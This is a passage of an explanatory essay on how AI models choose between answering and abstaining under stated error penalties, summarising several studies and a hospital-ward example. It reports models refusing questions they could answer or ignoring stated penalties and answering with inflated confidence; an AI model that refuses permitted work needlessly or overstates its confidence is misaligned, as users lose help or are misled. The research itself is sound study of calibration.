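At the ward's threshold, the model refuses 60 questions, 34 of which it would have answered correctly, but no other threshold in the table gives the ward a positive score. In the game, the same threshold would give up those 34 right answers to avoid 26 errors that would lose only 6.5 points in total. A compromise threshold of 0.75 lowers the game's score by 12.5 points and leaves the ward no better off than switching the model off.

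The ward's threshold depends on local facts, such as whether a pharmacist is on duty. If one is, a needless refusal leads only to a phone call, but a nurse working alone at night may have nobody to ask. In the table, a needless refusal loses only the one point that a right answer would have earned. If it lost four points instead, the threshold would fall from 0.9 to 9/13, or about 0.69, and the system should also answer questions it has an 80% chance of getting right. The hospital can know these local facts, but the model's developer usually can't.

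### What developers say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The December 2025 version ranked a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues call this ranking vague in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). It fits any error penalty above zero, so the game's threshold of 0.2 and the ward's 0.9 both satisfy it. OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, as it announced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

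The scores that companies publish imply more exact penalties. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which sets λ at 1. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's Gemini 3 announcement as an example of using accuracy as the headline result on SimpleQA, which sets λ at 0. A company may want a different penalty in a particular product than its published scores imply.

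Kalai and colleagues argue that no single penalty for errors would be right, so they propose stating the penalty in each question. Inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. Even for questions about the lift, overstating its capacity is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student.

### Writing the rule into the question

An open rubric adds the scoring rule to an existing test question. For a threshold of 0.75, the added text is "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%", followed by "Abstention is scored at 75% correct". For an ordinary accuracy test, it is "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure. Abstention is scored as incorrect."

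Let g be 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, and let a be 1 if the model abstains and 0 otherwise. The score is

s = g + t·a.

This is the credit version of Chow's rule. A credit of 0.75 is equivalent to an error penalty of 3, and Moon notes that the 2025 preprint misprints that penalty as 2. Kalai and colleagues state the credit in their prompts because they consider it easier to understand.

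With an open rubric, a cautious model doesn't have to score lower on accuracy, because it can guess when errors carry no penalty. On SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When the instructions ruled out abstaining, GPT-5-mini got more right than o4-mini, 21.8% against 20.2%. Answering almost every question added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so few of GPT-5-mini's refusals had been needless.

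The main case study tested whether an open rubric would reward developers for reducing hallucinations. In February 2026, the researchers ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the same questions under stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, and also with no stated rule. They then added a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer; otherwise it says "I don't know". When the rubric forbids abstaining, the model picks the better of its two answers instead.

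Each cell in the table gives the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | λ = 0, not stated | λ = 0, stated | λ = 1, not stated | λ = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

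The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, even though it removed many errors. Judging by the scores, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% of questions, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. When the rule was stated, the check improved every score, and it also did at penalties of 3 and 9.

Two details weaken the case for stating the rule. At λ = 0 the check helps because it no longer abstains, so the first two columns compare different procedures. At λ = 1 the check helps even when the model isn't told the penalty, so an unstated penalty would already give developers a reason to adopt it. Stating the penalty has a separate benefit for models without the check, which scored 0.03 to 0.20 higher when told that each error loses a point.

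Raising the stated threshold made the models abstain more in every case but one, but the increase was too small. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of λ = 3 and λ = 9, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right at λ = 3, and fewer than 90% at λ = 9.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. When a user doesn't say how bad a wrong answer would be, the developer's or operator's choice determines how readily the model answers rather than abstains.

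### Do models follow a stated penalty?

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) gave six models multiple-choice questions with the points for each outcome in the prompt. When a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, stating the points raised the average score on GPQA's science questions only from −3.66 to −3.47. In an extreme version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never raise the score. The models still refused only 6% to 42% of the questions.

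The same models refused 93% to 99% of the time when the researchers replaced the science question with a pure gamble at the same odds and payoffs. They could weigh the payoffs, but seldom did so while also answering a question. The average GPQA score rose to −1.31 when the researchers split the work into three requests, in which the model first answered, then estimated its confidence, then compared the expected points. Refusing every question would still have scored higher. When the penalty for an error was small, offering a refusal option slightly lowered the average score, because the models declined questions on which even a random guess would have gained points.

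Newer models can be just as unresponsive to stated penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that wrong answers would carry penalties of up to 100. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models still answered almost every question. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

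The researchers then decided for the models when to answer, by applying the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence. At penalties of 10 and above, this raised the scores of all ten models on the exam. GPT-5-mini's score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Yet all ten remained below zero because the stated confidence was too high. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, reported 89% confidence on average, with a calibration error of 0.50. An operator would have to recalibrate the stated confidence before relying on it.

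Confidence has some influence on what models decide. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models tested. According to Moon's summary of that research, large models also abstained more when told to use a higher threshold, but GPT-4o declined to answer 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%. The *Nature* case study also found that behavior shifted in the right direction, so the flat results on the harder exam may reflect the questions, the wording or the particular models.

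Much of the apparent effect of stating a penalty may come from mentioning abstention. Moon tested twelve versions of small open models on trivia questions, using the *Nature* wording. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed abstention (−0.8 percentage points). Without it, the same increase reduced abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires models to abstain more at a higher threshold.

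A test with only one penalty can't show that a model weighs the cost of an error, however often it abstains, because the model may be responding to the instruction rather than the penalty. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the right option from multiple-choice questions and stated penalties of 0.5, 1 or 2 points. It reports that the instruction to abstain affected the models more than the size of the penalty did. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), which used a penalty of 9, notes that stating the rule also draws attention to the option of declining.

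Poor self-knowledge isn't the whole explanation. Moon also showed the models their own answers with a stated probability that each was correct, then asked them whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.04.

Applying the threshold outside the model gave more control over how often it answered. Moon recalibrated each model's judgement of its own answer and released the answer only if the resulting probability exceeded the threshold. This system answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, whereas the models with the "I abstain" line answered 7% to 9% at every threshold. The external threshold scored clearly higher at 0.5, but the difference was small or uncertain at 0.75 and 0.9. Its performance also depended on suitable calibration data. After calibration on TriviaQA,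 the system answered 29% of PopQA's more obscure questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than it would have by refusing them all.

Training can make a model more responsive to the threshold in its prompt. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on questions with thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Its coverage fell from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, a threshold it had not seen in training. But asking for a reply of only a few words raised coverage to 93%, so a user could undo the learned caution without mentioning risk. Moon also cites research in which developers trained a separate model for each penalty, and these models beat an external threshold when penalties were high. An organisation with one fixed, high penalty may therefore benefit from building it into training, though it would have to retrain the model if the penalty changed.

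### One threshold, different groups

An operator who applies a threshold outside the model also decides, perhaps without noticing, who is affected by the errors. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied this with classifiers of photographs, X-rays and text. In each of the five data sets, a misleading clue usually accompanied the right label. For example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a network may learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, and whose condition may therefore be untreated.

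The researchers divided each data set into groups by label and misleading clue, then raised a single confidence threshold for all groups. Average accuracy on the answered cases rose in all five sets, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy gained less or lost accuracy. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the system answered half of all cases, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, where the system identified hair colour in photographs and the misleading clue was gender, the worst group's accuracy fell as the system abstained more.

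To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each case a margin, which is the network's confidence if its answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. A threshold removes the cases with margins near zero. This leaves confident right answers and confident errors, and the accuracy on these cases depends on the relative size of the two groups.

Suppose the margins in each of two groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the system answers only when its confidence is at least 1 on this scale.

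| Group | Average margin | Accuracy with no abstention | Coverage at the threshold | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| Second | −0.5 | 31% | 38% | 18% |

In the second group, the confident errors outnumber the confident right answers, so abstaining on the less confident cases leaves mostly errors. Jones and colleagues prove that for bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, raising the confidence threshold increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if accuracy starts below 50%.

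A group whose accuracy starts above 50% can still fall further behind. The systems tested did substantially worse on the worst group than imaginary systems that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chose which ones to give without regard to group. An owner who checked only average accuracy would see an improvement and miss the problem.

One tested remedy, applied before anyone sets a threshold, trains the classifier to reduce the loss on whichever group is doing worst. This brings the groups' accuracies closer together. Abstaining then improved the worst group's accuracy too, though small gaps remained on two data sets. The method needs group labels during training, which developers don't always have.

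These experiments predate current language models, but gpt-6-luna's gap between English and Urdu shows that a similar problem persists. An operator can set a separate threshold for each language, but still has to choose between equal error rates and equal coverage. The penalty for an error doesn't settle that choice, because it doesn't determine how mistakes and refusals should be divided between groups.
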